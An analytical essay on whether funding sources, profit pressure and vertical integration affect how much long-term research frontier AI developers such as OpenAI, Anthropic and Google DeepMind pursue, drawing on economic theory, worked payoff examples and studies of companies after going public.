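# How profit pressure and vertical integration shape the long-term research that frontier AI developers pursue

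## The claim and the companies it concerns

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of the largest in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five build products and do research. Some of that research contributes to the next model, but some needs funding now and may pay off only years later, or never.

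A common view holds that an AI developer's source of money decides how much long-term research it does. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on their models for income, so they must keep showing investors revenue and growth, and they concentrate on methods that sell now. Google and Meta have other profitable businesses and can wait. In *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Axios credited Google's cash with freeing DeepMind's scientists to do "blue sky" research, and quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as feeling no "immediate pressure" to make knee-jerk decisions. Hassabis was answering a question about advertising, so his remark is weaker evidence about research than it looks. In *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* (2025), Axios argued that OpenAI has no separate business to fund it, so it must borrow heavily and quickly build products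 that earn money. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind its chatbot. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected that description.

There are two propositions here, and the evidence could support one without the other.

1. Profit pressure shortens research horizons. Profit pressure is the need to show revenue, growth or a path to profit in order to keep funding or a share price. If the proposition is right, a developer whose next funding depends heavily on recent sales will give a smaller share of its staff and computing power to slow programmes.
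2. Integration with a profitable business lengthens research horizons. If this is right, a laboratory inside such a business will give a larger share to slow programmes than a similar laboratory outside one.

These are separate claims, because a parent company can take money away from a laboratory as well as supply it, and it has its own products to protect. Google has "a vast empire it has to defend", according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*. DeepMind's founders did not always want to belong to Google. They obtained a pledge of $1 billion to take the laboratory out of the company, and lawyers and bankers spent three years on the attempt, according to Axios' summary of a biography by Sebastian Mallaby.

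"Integration" also covers two different advantages. Vertical integration, in the strict sense, means that one company owns several stages of production, in this case chips, data centres, models and the products that use them. That can make experiments cheaper or easier to schedule. The other advantage is a profitable product elsewhere in the company that funds the AI work. Google has both advantages. SpaceX's satellite-internet service, Starlink, brings in cash but is not a stage in making AI.

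### Horizon, risk and variety

Arguments about "long-term research" tend to run together how long a bet takes, how likely it is to fail, and how unusual it is.

Horizon is the time between the first serious spending and the payoff, and is best measured in product cycles. A long-horizon research bet is a programme with an uncertain payoff that its backers expect only after several cycles. These cycles are short. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu reports in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. At that pace, a two-year programme counts as long, although it would be short in drug development.

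Risk is the chance that a bet produces nothing useful, and it can be high even when the horizon is short. A large training run takes only weeks or months, yet Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A data centre, by contrast, is slow to build but fairly sure to work once finished.

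Variety is how far a bet departs from what rivals are doing. A slow, risky programme can still be entirely conventional. Chen describes OpenAI's long-term roadmap as leading "towards an automated researcher". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (who writes as thezvi) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Two companies pursuing the same distant goal may both have long horizons, but they are making roughly the same bet.

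In early 2026 OpenAI dropped several projects that it regarded as "side quests", including its video generator Sora, and turned towards coding tools for businesses, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. Cancelling Sora, which was already a product, narrowed the range of OpenAI's work. Whether it also made that work less long-term depends on what the video research was for.

It might have been for a world model, a system that learns to predict how an environment will change, including in response to a particular action. A robot with a world model could simulate actions before taking them.

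Continual learning is another slower research programme. Its goal is a model that keeps acquiring knowledge and skills without losing the ones it already has. The main obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task sharply worsens performance on old ones.

The labels "world models" and "continual learning" each cover work that could sell this year and work that could not, so neither label alone shows how long-term the research is. A video generator may produce a convincing clip of a cup falling off a table, but *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a plausible future from a prediction that responds faithfully to an agent's actions or helps it decide. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention and which hidden variables matter for control.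 The term "continual learning" has also broadened. The classical version changes the model's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, also include memory stores and libraries of saved skills that sit outside the model. A company can add a memory feature to a chatbot fairly quickly, but getting the model itself to keep learning without forgetting is slower and less certain. Jerry Tworek, then a vice-president of research at OpenAI, reportedly could not get enough computing power for his work on continual learning (The Hans India, *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*).

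### Where the money goes and where it comes from

A frontier developer pays for staff and for the computing power it uses for experiments, training and serving customers. Researchers run experiments, usually at smaller scale, to find out which ideas work. Training, in the narrow sense, is the final run that produces a named model. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model each time a customer uses it. Computing power costs more than staff does. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025.

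In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. They found that final runs were also a minority of this spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, models that are never released, and basic research.

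That remainder does not measure long-horizon research, because it counts work on a five-year idea together with tests for a model due in the spring. In his rebuttal, Chen said that "long-term, foundational research" accounts for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Unless that split had changed considerably by the time Chen spoke, his statement holds only under a generous definition that counts nearly all of the company's research as long-term and foundational.

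The same chips can often run either an experiment or a customer's query, so profit pressure would affect research through how a company divides its computing power. The Irish Times reports that researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, apply to senior executives for computing "credits". A slow programme can therefore end without anyone cancelling it, if executives keep granting it fewer credits than it needs.

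The money for these chips comes from several places, each with its own kind of impatience:

- Customers pay for what works today.
- Venture investors pay in rounds. Economists call this staged financing, since each round depends on progress since the last. OpenAI lowered the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion, Huxiu reports, at a time when its revenue had been roughly flat for two months.
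- A parent company moves money between its divisions, an arrangement that economists call an internal capital market. The laboratory then has one investor to persuade, which helps only while headquarters stays persuaded.
- Public shareholders cannot demand their money back, but they can sell, and a lower share price makes it costlier for the company to raise more.

Lenders have also become important, and they complicate the sorting of companies that follows.

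### Sorting the developers

An independent developer is one whose main business is AI models. An integrated firm contains a frontier developer alongside other large businesses.

| Developer | Kind | Main sources of money | What the company owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent | Subscriptions, business customers, some advertising; private funding rounds | Models and products; very little of its hardware |
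| Anthropic | Independent | Mostly sales of its Claude models and tools; private funding rounds | Models and products; very little of its hardware |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | Google's advertising and cloud businesses | Chip designs, data centres, models, products with billions of users |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Integrated | Meta's advertising business | Data centres, models, social networks |
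| SpaceX's AI division | Integrated, with an unusual mix | Satellite internet, rent from other AI developers, public shareholders | Data centres, models, the social network X |
| Startups without a product | Independent | Venture rounds | Little besides their research |

How much computing power a company owns is a poor guide to how much its AI laboratory can use. Epoch AI's first-pass guess is that DeepMind and Meta's laboratory each get about half of their parent company's compute, because the rest goes to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses. Epoch's median estimates put OpenAI, which rents its compute, slightly ahead of DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could easily have had more.

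SpaceX fits its row worst. It merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 (Nairametrics, *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*, 2026), which on paper gave xAI a parent with cash. But the AI division makes its money mainly by renting data-centre capacity to outside developers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). SpaceX's own researchers cannot use the chips it rents out, so although owning the hardware makes slow research possible, every hour of that research forgoes rental income.

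The startups are small by comparison, but they help separate the two propositions because they have no sales to protect and no parent company to support them. Holmes, in *Google, xAI and OpenAI Will Be Hard for Startups to Beat*, describes a group of them, some with founders from OpenAI, seeking multibillion-dollar valuations with "scant products or revenue to speak of". Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that competing at the frontier takes enormous computing power and a tolerance for long losses, which favours the incumbents. If such startups still sustain slow research programmes for years, then long-term research does not require a profitable parent.

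All of these categories are changing. Anthropic still rents, but its long leases now support the construction of data centres and the purchase of chips on its behalf. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that expansion. Google and the chip company Broadcom have promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop, so Google is Anthropic's rival, supplier and partial guarantor. Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026), and OpenAI is preparing to list in the first half of 2027.

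The integrated firms have started to need outside capital. In October, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported its second straight quarter of negative free cash flow, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, had never been negative before 2026 in its 22 years as a public company. Alphabet issued bonds and sold new shares during the quarter, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports. Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). Hassabis made his remark about feeling no immediate pressure before these events.

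It is probably better, then, to compare companies by how soon they will need outside money again and how much of their production they own. Alphabet is a useful test because it came to depend much more on outside money in 2026 while still owning its chips and data centres. If profit pressure is what shortens research horizons, DeepMind's should be getting shorter now.

### What would count against the claim

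No single kind of evidence can settle this question. Economic theory can specify when a company gains by waiting, but not whether Google or OpenAI meets those conditions. Statistical studies compare many firms, but few of them look much like a frontier developer. Famous industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs show how patient funding worked in practice, but people tend to remember the successes. Company accounts report total research spending, but not how much of it goes to long-term work. News reports about company decisions are the most direct evidence, but their sources are often people who opposed the decision and lost. Publications are easy to count, but a laboratory that stops publishing may still be doing the research.

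The claim about profit pressure would be weaker if developers that badly needed new funding kept their long-term programmes at about the same share of staff and compute, or if cuts to those programmes had causes other than money. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025, an internal call to improve ChatGPT, came after Google released a stronger model. Competition of that kind can affect an integrated firm just as much. The claim about integration would be weaker if integrated firms closed long-term programmes they could still easily fund, or if independent developers sustained similar programmes for as long.

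Events in 2026 provide evidence for both sides. OpenAI told staff to plan around near-term revenue, and Google broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Every laboratory drops projects, so a closure means little unless we know what the company started or continued with the people and chips it freed.

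## Economic theory of who can afford to wait

Whether a slow research project is worth starting depends partly on whether the company will still have money when it pays off. Take two projects that each cost 100. Project A pays 160 after one year, with probability 0.9. Project B pays 2,000 after seven years, with probability 0.2. Later money is worth less, so divide each expected payoff by 1.1 for every year of waiting (a discount rate of 10%), then subtract the cost:

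- A: (0.9 × 160) ÷ 1.1 − 100 ≈ +31
- B: (0.2 × 2,000) ÷ 1.1⁷ − 100 ≈ +105

A company with secure funding should choose B. If the company instead has a 15% chance each year of failing to refinance and having to close, it must survive one such year for A and seven in a row for B. The chance of surviving all seven is only 32%. A's value falls to about +11 and B's to about −34.

The research is as promising as before, but the funding risk alone has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10% to about 29%. A much smaller risk would also change the decision. A overtakes B once the risk reaches about 7% a year, and B stops being worth doing at just under 10%.

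The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory inside a large company, except that the risk is cancellation by the parent company rather than a failure to refinance. So a parent company lengthens research horizons only if, in a typical year, it is less likely to cancel B than outside investors are to abandon an independent developer. Economists have several theories about what determines that risk, and about why the true figure may be lower than 2,000.

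### Why sound projects lose their funding

Funding can disappear even when a project is going well. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, model a young company that needs another round of money whenever its latest attempt is inconclusive. Each investor has to guess whether the others will fund the next round. If investors expect the others not to, they should not invest either, and a viable company fails although its prospects have not changed.

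The company could protect itself by raising more money at the start. But its investors would lose the chance to stop funding it after a bad result, and that chance is worth most when the project is most uncertain. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does the most damage to the most innovative companies. Some very new technologies may need a "hot" financial market to get started.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) shows the value of being able to stop a project early. In its example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an early test has a 10% chance of going well, and a good result would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $890 on average (10% of $10,000, minus the $110 cost). Since a good result happens one time in ten, and the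 project can be stopped otherwise, the test is worth up to $89. If the test costs less than that, the project is worth funding in stages.

Staging can make Project B worth funding in the same way. Suppose the company first spends 20 of the project's cost on a one-year test with a 40% chance of a good result. If the result is good, it spends the other 80 for a 50% chance of the 2,000. The overall chance of success is still 20%. Even with the 15% refinancing risk, B is now worth about +21 instead of −34, because the company usually doesn't spend the other 80.

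Staged financing is therefore compatible with long research if early results are informative and cheap. Kerr and colleagues contrast software with renewable energy, where a company may have to build a large plant to find out whether its technology works. Biotechnology is slow and expensive too, but a startup can sell a half-proven drug to a pharmaceutical company, because patents protect the drug and the buyer can check the evidence. AI research probably includes both extremes, since researchers can test many ideas on small models but may need a large training run to test others.

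The 15% is the number most likely to be wrong for AI. Using it means assuming the danger returns every year. If the company faces only one dangerous year and has secure funding after that, B is worth about +74 and still beats A. A company approaching a large share sale might be in this position, if the proceeds lasted long enough.

The example also assumes that investors may lose patience before a distant payoff arrives. Some seem willing to wait, judging by the valuations that startups without a product are seeking. While they remain willing, an independent developer's yearly risk could be below 7%, and it could choose B without a parent company. But their willingness can fade quickly, as OpenAI's lower target for its latest funding round suggests.

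### How much of the payoff the company keeps

The 2,000 is only what the company itself collects, and research often benefits other people too. The economist Richard Nelson made this the central point of *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research is hard to steer, and its results may be useful in fields where the company has no business. A company that counts only its own gains will therefore do less basic research than would be best for society.

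Nelson thought companies with a broad range of activities would do more basic research, because they could use a discovery wherever it led. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's example of the chemist Wallace Carothers, whose work at Du Pont began with no practical goal. Du Pont expected almost any breakthrough in that area of chemistry to be valuable to it, and the work led to nylon.

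Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached a similar conclusion by treating research as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost. Using it in a product reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. The problem is worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research.

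Even without funding risk, leakage is enough to make Project B unattractive. If rivals copy the result and the company keeps half the payoff, B is worth only about +3. Results from a quick project can leak too, but the company has at least started selling by the time rivals catch up.

This theory does not neatly separate integrated developers such as Google from independent ones such as OpenAI. Leakage discourages both, so any advantage for Google has to come from the breadth of its business. Google can use a discovery in many places, including its search engine, cloud business and phone system. But general-purpose AI models are already used across many industries, so an independent developer that sells one may have nearly as many uses for a better training method. Either company can also limit leakage by keeping the method secret and selling only access to the model.

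In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson revised parts of his earlier argument. He accepted that he had been wrong to assume that companies could not patent basic science. He also came to think that much "basic" research is aimed at practical problems, and gave computer science as an example. If that is true of AI, private companies have more reason to fund fundamental work than the 1959 paper implied.

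In his other correction, Nelson argued that researchers often cannot even imagine the path their work will take, let alone attach a probability to it. A company considering the seven-year programme on continual learning in the example would not know that its chance of success is 0.2. Two equally patient companies could estimate that chance differently and make opposite decisions.

### Managers who need to look good now

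The discussion so far has assumed that a company acts in its owners' long-term interest, but its managers may have reasons not to. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains how managers who care about the current share price can damage a company even when investors are fully rational.

Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise current earnings by skipping investments that would have paid off later, and outsiders cannot see exactly what they skipped. Investors know this happens, so they assume that every company's earnings are somewhat inflated. If one manager refuses to inflate them, investors still discount the company's earnings. No manager therefore gains by being the first to stop, even though everyone would be better off if all of them did.

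In Stein's model, managers end up demanding a return of *h* before they will invest, where

1 + *h* = [(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + πα ÷ *r*]

Here *r* is the return that investors require, π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at today's price, and α is the weight that current earnings carry in investors' forecasts. If π is zero, *h*, the lowest return managers accept, equals *r*, and they make every worthwhile investment. If *r* is 10% and π is only 2%, *h* is about 23% when α is 0.5 and about 14% when α is 0.1.

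Both π and α affect profit pressure. Stein treats π as a measure of how much a company depends on the stock market, so a company with less spare cash has a higher π. But α is low for a startup whose future depends on a product it has not yet built, because its current earnings tell investors little. Stein repeats a money manager's joke that investors don't worry about a high-tech startup's current earnings until they turn positive.

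OpenAI and Anthropic once looked like Stein's startups, but they now have large sales from which investors can extrapolate, so α has probably risen. Investors may press for sales growth more than for profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) point out that investors can shift their emphasis between growth and profit margins, and that companies can change strategy too. A developer whose investors watch growth could raise it by moving chips from research to serving customers.

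Stein's argument depends on outsiders being unable to see managers sacrifice long-term investment. He therefore expects managers to cut visible spending, such as on a new factory, last. For AI, this suggests that profit pressure will do less harm to data-centre construction than to how a company divides its computing power internally, which its accounts do not show.

Michael Jensen, a finance economist, thought by contrast that market pressure stopped managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that suited only themselves. Stein concedes that some evidence fits both accounts. When companies cut investment after a debt-financed buyout, for instance, they may be cutting waste, good long-term projects or both.

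### Rewarding people whose projects fail

A company with plenty of money can still produce little long-term research, because its employees choose safer work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who works for two periods and can use a familiar method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the familiar one, but a single success makes it the better choice for the second period.

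Suppose the familiar method works 60% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 90%. Trying the new method is then worthwhile if its initial chance of success is above about 46%. The employee can accept worse odds at first because, if the new method fails, they lose only one period and can then return to the familiar one.

Ordinary performance pay discourages experimentation, because an employee who loses money or a job after one failure will stay with the familiar method. Under Manso's best contract, the employer tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. An employee who fails first and then succeeds should earn more than one who does the reverse. The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance and give prompt feedback so that the employee knows when to change course.

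Large companies struggle to make that promise credible. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and aimed for 30% of its experiments to fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that with too many failures "we just won't be accepted".

In another model, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that investors who tolerate early failure choose less radical projects, because they have given up some of their freedom to stop a project. Kerr and colleagues argue similarly that large companies struggle to end failing projects and so tend to start safer ones, although there are exceptions. By this reasoning, a patient parent company may fund long-term research that is also rather conventional.

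Manso's model may not fit AI researchers well. The employee in the model fears dismissal, but a well-known AI researcher can probably find another job or start a company after a failed project, so failure may be less of a threat than in the model. The researcher can also leave before receiving the reward for late success, which makes that reward a weaker incentive.

### What a profitable parent can add

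Arrow thought that a private company could partly solve the problem of risk by being large. If it runs many projects, each small compared with its net revenue, it "acts as its own insurance company". A modest research team costs little relative to Google's revenue, but the data centres behind frontier models cost too much to count as small, as Alphabet's negative free cash flow shows. A parent company can therefore insure a slow research idea only while the idea is cheap, and that idea may become expensive just when it starts to work and needs a large training run.

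A parent company can also move money to the projects where it will do the most good, which Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls "winner-picking". A bank can only lend or refuse, whereas a parent controls the projects and can take money from one to give to another. Suppose that projects A and B belong to two separate companies, each with 50 and no way to raise more. Neither project can start, but if one company owned both, it could put the whole 100 into B.

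The benefit therefore exists even if the parent can raise no more money than its divisions could have raised alone. But it depends on headquarters judging the projects well, which Stein suggests may be easier when they are few and closely related. Alphabet's choices are harder to compare because it can use the same chips for DeepMind's research or rent them to cloud customers, and only the rental has a known price.

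The advantage can also shrink when cash runs short. *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, by Dai, Giroud and colleagues, adds risk and cash reserves to the winner-picking argument. In their model, a division's funding depends on its risk as well as its productivity, and a company that needs cash may even spin off a productive division.

In 1986, the economist David Teece gave a different reason for integration. He argued that inventors often lose the profits to others because a new product needs what he called complementary assets to succeed, such as manufacturing, distribution and service. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns those assets. For example, the British company EMI introduced the CT scanner, then lost the market to companies with stronger positions in medical equipment.

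On Teece's argument, Google should expect to keep more of the 2,000 than a startup would, because it already has the chips, the data centres and billions of users. But he thought renting works well when an asset is standard and has several suppliers, and that ownership matters more when the asset and the invention depend on each other. An independent developer that rents ordinary AI chips loses little, unless chips are scarce or its suppliers are also its rivals. Anthropic, which relies on Google for some of its computing power, has to consider both possibilities.

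Owning these assets can also weaken a company's reason to invent. If Google can profit by copying a rival's discovery and offering it to its own users, it can let the rival take the risk on Project B.

### What a parent can take away

The first drawback comes from Stein's model of short-sighted managers. Combining a research company with a profitable one reduces the research company's need for outside money, which lowers π. But investors learn much from a mature business's current earnings, so the combined company has a higher α than the research company had alone. Managers may then cut research spending to protect the mature business's results. Stein's example is a biotechnology company that would do better on its own, even though its partner has cash to spare.

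He offers suggestive evidence from Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in outside technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's earnings until new accounting rules in 1985 required the company to include them. These investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research budget kept growing. A single company's experience proves little, but it shows why it could matter whether a laboratory's losses appear in its parent's quarterly results.

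An incumbent gains less than an outsider from an invention that displaces its own product, which economists call Arrow's replacement effect. Suppose a new method would earn its owner 100 a year. An outsider would gain the full 100, but a monopolist already earning 40 from the old method would gain only 60. Arrow proved that when an invention is good enough to drive out the old method completely, the monopolist's incentive to invent is smaller than the outsider's by exactly the profit it already makes.

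If Project B's success would wipe out existing products worth 1,000 to the company, the net gain is 1,000 and B is worth about +3, even with perfectly secure funding. This effect could therefore cancel almost all of the benefit of having a rich parent company.

The effect is easy to exaggerate for AI, however, because Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and Google's rivals can invent too. If OpenAI or a startup is going to displace Google's search engine anyway, the company would lose the 1,000 whether or not it pursued B, so the full 2,000 counts as a gain. Also, in Arrow's model, the outsider's incentive exceeds the monopolist's by a smaller proportion as the invention gets bigger, so a company with 40 to lose has little reason to avoid an invention worth 4,000.

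The effect also applies to firms that aren't integrated, except startups without a product, which have no existing revenue to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from today's language models, and a different kind of AI could displace those too.

Jensen objected to integration because he thought it led to waste. In 1986 he argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend the surplus on expansion instead of returning it to shareholders. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. The usual accounting figure subtracts all capital spending, including spending on bad projects. Alphabet's free cash flow is negative by the usual measure, but the company could still be wasting money in the way Jensen described, because some of the data centres it is building may not be worth their cost.

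Jensen's argument implies that persistence in slow research is not always a good sign. A rich parent company might keep funding Project B for years after the evidence had turned against it. Any survey of projects would count this as long-term research, even though stopping would have been the better decision.

Internal politics may distort spending further. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, model a company whose division managers can spend their time either on useful work or on making themselves attractive to other employers. Managers of weak divisions lose less by neglecting their work, so they spend more time courting other employers. The chief executive wants to keep them, and loses less personally by giving them a bigger investment budget than by paying them more. Strong divisions therefore end up subsidising weak ones. The problem is worst when the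 divisions differ greatly and the chief executive has little stake in the results.

This need not hurt an AI laboratory. A "weak" division here is one that makes poor use of new investment, not one that has no sales yet. Internal politics will therefore give a laboratory too much money if its research has poor prospects and too little if its prospects are excellent. Scharfstein and Stein also note that their result holds only if managers in promising industries do not have much better job offers than everyone else. Leading AI researchers plainly do, so they may be able to bargain for extra computing power whether or not their division is weak.

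### If research gets faster

These arguments matter less if the wait gets shorter. Suppose the automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic are both pursuing brings Project B's payoff forward from year seven to year three. With the same 15% yearly refinancing risk, B rises from −34 to about +85, compared with +11 for A. B would beat A at any wait of less than about five years. On these numbers, a developer under heavy profit pressure should choose the more ambitious project even if its investors and owners stay the same.

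That result is sensitive to what else changes when research speeds up.

| Project B, with refinancing risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Pays in year seven, 15% risk each year | −34 |
| Pays in year three, 15% risk each year | +85 |
| Pays in year three, but still needs seven funding rounds with a 15% risk at each | −4 |
| Pays in year three, 15% risk each year, and faster rivals halve the payoff | −8 |

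The third row matters because frontier research uses so much computing power. A programme that runs the same number of experiments in less than half the time spends money more than twice as fast, so the company may have to go back to investors as many times as before. In that case, the shorter schedule does little to reduce its funding risk, and an integrated firm would keep much of its advantage, provided that its own cash could cover the faster spending.

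The last row follows because rivals can use the same tools. If everybody's research speeds up, competitors will copy or overtake a discovery sooner, leaving the company less time to profit from it. The gain may also be uneven. AI can write code and run experiments quickly, but a robotics programme still has to wait for real machines to move, and a new chip still needs a factory.

Expecting faster research can even be a reason to delay. For the company with secure funding, B is worth +105 if it starts today and takes seven years. If the company waits two years and the project then takes only three, B is worth about +166 today. Starting now looks as good as waiting only if the work already under way can speed up too. If the last five years of work shrank at the same rate, B would be worth about +170. Because the two values are so close, even a very patient company could reasonably spend the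 next two years on better research tools and start the seven-year programme later.

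## Statistical studies of ownership, funding and research

Economists have tested several of these theories on real companies. A recurring difficulty is that companies choose how to raise money. If a company sells shares to the public just after a breakthrough, its research will probably look worse over the next few years whoever owns it, because breakthroughs are rare. A fair test compares companies that ended up with different owners or funders for reasons unrelated to their research.

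Researchers often use patents to compare innovation across many companies. They count a company's patents for a rough estimate of how much it invents, and count the later patents that cite them for a rough estimate of how important those inventions were.

### After a company goes public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. In the United States, a company files a registration statement and then spends a few months finding buyers, and some companies withdraw before the sale. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed their IPOs with companies that filed in the same year but withdrew and stayed private. Both groups had wanted to go public, so they were at a similar stage of development.

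Weak research might itself lead a company to withdraw its plan to go public, so Bernstein relied on chance movements in the stock market. Companies are more likely to withdraw when the technology-heavy NASDAQ index falls in the two months after they file. Economists call an outside influence of this kind an instrument. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 companies go public when the market is steady and 70 do when it falls. Suppose also that each company's patents are scored by citations, with 1 as the average for the same year and technology. If the average score later turns out to be 0.08 higher among companies that faced a falling market, the 20 extra withdrawals have to account for the difference, which works out at 0.4 for each extra company that withdrew.

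Bernstein estimated that going public reduced citations to a company's patents by 40% over the next five years, while the number of patents stayed the same. Inventors who remained did less influential work, and key inventors were more likely to leave. The companies partly compensated by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Patents from those acquisitions made up almost a third of the newly listed companies' portfolios and were better than the ones the companies produced themselves.

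The method fails if a two-month market swing affects research other than through the decision to list, for example by signalling a lasting change in demand for technology. Bernstein checked for this by looking at swings outside the period when companies were deciding, and found no effect. The size of the estimate is less certain, since Bernstein's 2011 draft put the fall at about 50%. The estimate also describes only companies that two bad months could deter from listing, and a company determined to list in any market might respond differently.

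Citations are also a poor guide to horizon. The 2011 draft counts them only in the year a patent is approved and the following three years. A seven-year programme like Project B might produce no patents during the study, and a discovery that other inventors took a decade to appreciate would look like a failure. Bernstein's result is about how influential the research was, which is closer to what section one called variety than to horizon.

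It is also unclear whether short-sighted managers were responsible. Listing gives a company money to turn its inventions into products, so it might sensibly shift towards that work. Private companies might also have been doing too much novel research to begin with. Bernstein leans towards the explanation that managers worried about their careers, partly because citations fell less when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. But companies that give one person both jobs may differ in other ways, and Bernstein calls this evidence only suggestive. If the explanation is right, Anthropic should suffer less than most companies, because its listing leaves the founders in control.

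*Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes another study, which also found that companies' innovations became more conservative after an IPO, although the number of innovations increased. Neither result shows that stock markets are bad for innovation overall. Bernstein pointed out in 2012 that the prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start and fund innovative companies. An inventor who leaves a newly listed company may also do better work at their next company.

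### Whether listed companies invest too little

Bernstein studied what kind of research companies do. Other economists have studied how much companies invest, and they disagree sharply.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using more than 400,000 annual observations of private companies between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in opportunities. According to NYU Stern, an earlier version of the paper found that average annual investment was equal to nearly 10% of assets at private companies and 4% at listed ones.

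That gap could mean that managers of listed companies are lazy rather than short-sighted, so Asker and colleagues looked for a pattern that only short-sightedness predicts. They measured how strongly each company's share price reacts to news about its earnings. This sensitivity is close to α in Stein's model, the weight that investors give to current earnings. Where share prices did not react, listed and private companies responded equally well to opportunities. The more strongly prices reacted, the less responsive listed companies were, while the responsiveness of private companies did not change.

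Asker and colleagues also dispute an implication of Stein's model, that managers will protect spending investors can see, such as a new factory. They argue that investors may see what a company spends without knowing how much it *should* spend. A manager can then cut investment and hope that investors take the higher profit as a sign of a stronger business. If they are right, profit pressure could reduce even data-centre construction.

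The matched sample pairs large private companies with small listed ones because the two groups overlap at those sizes, so it includes no company comparable to Alphabet. The study also covers investment in general, not research.

Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang (2023), in *Do IPO Firms Become Myopic?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used Census Bureau records covering almost six million firm-years and matched companies that later listed with similar ones that stayed private. In the five years after an IPO, the listed companies grew faster and responded more to new opportunities than the private ones. Their advantage then faded but did not reverse. Even in industries where short-sightedness seemed most likely, listed companies did not underinvest.

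A company's early characteristics explain much of that growth. Maksimovic and colleagues identified the 1% of companies that looked most likely to list, based on their initial condition. After fifteen years, those that listed were 29 times as large as ordinary companies, while those that stayed private were 14 times as large. Listing can therefore explain at most the gap between 14 and 29, and some of that gap may reflect early promise that the records did not capture.

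The best figures on research spending come from tax returns. In *Investment differences between public and private firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used a representative sample of American corporations. They found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets than comparable private ones. In a 2018 version, Feldman and colleagues also followed individual companies over time and found that they put a larger share of their investment into R&D after listing and a smaller share after going private. However, companies choose when to list, and some probably list because they already plan expensive research.

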